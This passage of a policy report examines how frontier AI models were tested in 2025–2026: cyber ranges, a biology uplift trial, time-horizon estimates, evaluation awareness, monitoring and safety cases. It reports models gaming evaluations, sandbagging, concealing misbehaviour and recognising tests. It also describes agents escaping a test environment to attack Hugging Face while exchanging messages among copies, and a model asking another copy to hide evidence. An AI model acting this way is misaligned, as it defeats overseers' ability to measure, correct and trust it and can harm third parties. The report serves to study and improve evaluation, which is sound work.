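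But a certificate for an open-weight model covers only the version evaluators tested. Users can modify the model after it is published, so evaluators would have to test beforehand what it could do once modified. China's 2025 framework acknowledges that criminals could turn open models into malicious ones, but the only technical remedy it proposes is stronger assessment of security flaws that spread from one model to another.

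The Australian committee has made the most concrete proposal for recognising foreign evaluations. It suggests that laboratories training models abroad could meet Australia's requirements through the network of institutes, so that a small institute would not have to repeat every test. Most of those laboratories are in the United States, where the member institute has stopped publishing its findings, so Australia would have to obtain the results in confidence or take them on trust.

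## What testing showed in 2025 and 2026

It isn't clear that tests became more reliable after 2024, which matters to any country that relies on another's results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. But evaluators also ran longer and more realistic tests than any government had published in 2024, including a simulated attack on a company and a large laboratory trial.

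### A simulated attack on a company network

In British tests in 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed all three hacking tasks above apprentice level. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Each of those tasks tests a separate skill, but an attack on a real company takes dozens of steps across many computers. The British institute built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on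 average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

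Ten attempts leave a lot of room for chance. An exact 95% interval for *x* successes in *n* attempts runs from *p<sub>L</sub>* to *p<sub>U</sub>*, where

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025$$

A model whose true success rate was at the interval's lower limit would match or beat the observed score only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper limit would score that low or lower only 2.5% of the time. The interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and 26% to 88% for six in ten.

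The intervals overlap so much that these counts alone don't show the newer version is better. If both versions were equally good and finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had got stuck, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

But even the lower limit is worrying, because an attacker with a 7% chance of success per attempt would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. And three recorded successes prove that the model can succeed, however wide the interval. The institute could therefore conclude that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had got inside.

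The tests showed little about how the model would perform against better-defended companies, because the ranges had no staff or software actively defending them and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. UK AISI listed the same gaps in a later comparison of open-weight models. Ten attempts at one network are also weak evidence of how often a model would succeed on a different one.

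### Novices in a laboratory

The 2024 biology results came from written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted hands-on tasks. Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, they worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

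The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

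The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved harder than expected. They calculated that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In a combined analysis designed after seeing the low completion rates, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These models most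 likely helped modestly, and a very large effect looks unlikely.

The trial still changed what specialists believed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey in which 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists forecast success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), says several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

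*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, with models from the same period. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. That comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The difference between the two studies is still plausible, because written advice can answer a question directly, while growing cells also takes manual skill and the ability to see when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

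These results don't settle how much risk the models of late 2026 pose. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The trial's participants often got wrong DNA sequences from the models they used, and later systems built for biology make fewer such errors. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes newer agents that can do some biological design work themselves, and warns that they could also help experts. The trial didn't test experts, nor did it cover getting materials and setting up a laboratory. The trial's researchers say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

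### Models that outgrew their tests

Alongside the ranges, the British institute uses shorter hacking tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. Under the institute's test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the 80% time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

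How much better is unclear, because the institute has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process, which the institute set to keep the results comparable with those of older models. Without the limit, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a time horizon.

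The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models follow long-term trends and are not a sudden jump. It cites a largely accurate forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. That is good evidence about software engineering, but hacking may have progressed faster, and six tasks that a model always solves cannot show whether it has.

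METR ran into a similar limit with its own software tasks. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It ran into a worse problem in June 2026, when it tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got three figures that were impossible to reconcile (METR, 2026).

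The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
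| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators don't learn whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Leaving these attempts out avoids that, but it also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. That is why the upper limit of that estimate is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If a law had set a threshold of 40 hours, the model would have been below it with cheating counted as failure and above it on the other two estimates.

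METR considered none of the figures robust, but it concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on long-term trends and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's own evidence, though it may well be right. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

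### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to detect than cheating, which evaluators can often see in the record of what a model did. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. This shows that awareness can grow substantially during training, though the size of the increase may not apply to other models.

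Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations that it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour at a rate of

$$\text{observed rate} = 0.10 \times (1-a)$$

With awareness at 2%, testers would measure 9.8%. At 20.6%, they would measure 7.9% and might conclude that the model had become safer, although its behaviour in real use had not changed. At 90%, they would measure 1%.

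In tests of ability, a model's awareness that it is being tested mainly casts doubt on its failures, because it may have underperformed on purpose (known as sandbagging). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, but warns that strange behaviour in an experiment may not carry over to real use.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour and so would probably notice worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more that the model had learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, but it means evaluators need other evidence to tell whether a model with cleaner results behaves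 better or hides its behaviour better.

### When tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went outside the test environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had similar aims, but that model exploited the test itself.

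Similar failures occurred in tests of Anthropic's models and of Kimi K3, so the problem was not confined to one developer or country.

The incidents provide evidence that benchmarks of hacking ability can't provide, but they don't replace measurement. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tests ended without trouble, so outsiders can't work out how often such behaviour occurs or whether newer models are more prone to it.

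Thorough testing can also be dangerous. To bring out a model's full hacking ability, testers give it powerful tools and disable safeguards, but this also lets a mistake in the test environment do more damage. Tighter limits would make the test safer but less thorough.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August while it strengthened its research environments, expanded monitoring and improved its security logs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The reasons included the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking.

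### Harder and more realistic tests

When models outgrow a test, part of the answer is to build a harder one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that information about those flaws had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two flaws that nobody had reported before.

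Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used real software and hardware with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates on its FrontierCyber tests:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This test clearly separates the two models and leaves room for improvement, unlike an old benchmark on which every leading model scores close to 100%. But both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the ratings don't reflect how difficult the challenges are for these models. That makes the zeros in the last row less reassuring, since the next model may not need to improve much to solve an elite challenge.

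These harder tests affected OpenAI's decisions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Further tests led it to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. In one of them, Campus Technology reports, Astra combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system. That result is a better basis for a decision than most of the evidence from 2024, because the target was real and well defended.

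Such tests are hard for outsiders to check. A company can't publish the details of an unknown flaw until someone has fixed it, and after that the test no longer works on the current software. A second team could still test an older version or receive the details in confidence. The British institute plans to add monitoring and active defences to its ranges, which would make them more realistic without putting real software at risk.

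Realistic tests take longer in biology. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial's organiser therefore proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests are still accurate. The organiser thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the set of written questions that the US institute used in 2024.

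This plan assumes that a company can correct a mistake after release by tightening its safeguards if a trial finds that an online model is more dangerous than expected. It can't do so for weights people have already downloaded, so models with public weights need the stronger evidence before release.

### Looking inside the model

More realistic tests should be harder for a model to recognise, but they can't show how it would behave if it did recognise them. Researchers hope to find out by studying its internal representations, the patterns of numbers it produces as it works. They might look for a pattern that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress that pattern, and see whether the model behaves differently. If it behaves worse, the original result was too optimistic.

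It is difficult to know what a pattern inside a model means. A model may have billions or trillions of parameters and spreads information across many of them, so researchers often can't trace how a given input led to a given output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current methods depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. A pattern that seems to mean "this is a test" might instead mark unusual wording, and suppressing it could then change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognising a test.

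Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is much easier to read. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning. METR thinks it is important that OpenAI does not train its models to make this reasoning look good, because that could teach a model to hide its intentions. Written reasoning has already helped evaluators notice when models are thinking about being tested. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so reasoning that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than reasoning that does.

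### Monitoring after release

Some problems appear only when large numbers of people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. In another study, models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed similar. Both findings support monitoring models after release, as drug regulators monitor medicines for side effects.

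Evidence from inside the laboratories also supports monitoring. OpenAI monitored its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol and found incidents that METR then took into account, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A short evaluation before release might never have produced that situation.

Nobody can count the incidents that monitoring misses. A fall in detected incidents might mean that the model has improved, that people are using it differently, or that the model has learned to avoid the monitor. METR says that outsiders can't determine which explanation is right through ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Developers also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers.

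Monitoring that begins at release would also have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Monitoring during development can limit such damage if it alerts someone in time to stop the agents. But monitoring can't prevent the harm from a rare but catastrophic use, such as help with a biological weapon, if the company detects it only after an attack.

### Safety cases

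No single method is good enough, so some researchers want developers to combine the evidence in a safety case. This is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear plant operators already have to make one, and the model report that the EU's Code requires serves a similar purpose.

A company that wants to offer a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability as an online service might use four claims to argue that the risk of a serious attack is acceptable.

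| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't break into well-defended networks | Cyber ranges | The British ranges had no active defenders |
| Safeguards stop most attackers | Red teams' attempts to get past them | Other people may find methods that the red teams missed |
| Monitoring catches most of the remaining misuse | Records of past detections | Nobody can count undetected misuse |
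| The model didn't hold back in tests | Its written reasoning and internal representations | A model may recognise a test without leaving clear evidence |

Setting out the argument like this shows which claims need better evidence and how doubts can accumulate. If the conclusion depends on all four claims, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%.

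The calculation is different when one protection can make up for another's failure. If safeguards and monitoring each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both, which is why developers use several layers. But the failures may be linked, because an attacker who disguises a request well enough to get past the safeguards may also fool the monitor. The true figure could then be much closer to 10%, so a good safety case would have to include tests of the layers together.

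There is still little evidence that safety cases work for frontier AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research proposals and some companies' safety frameworks that mention them, but the AI industry has nothing like the nuclear industry's long experience of checking safety cases against how plants perform. A company can write a persuasive safety case based on weak tests, and the 2026 review found no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.
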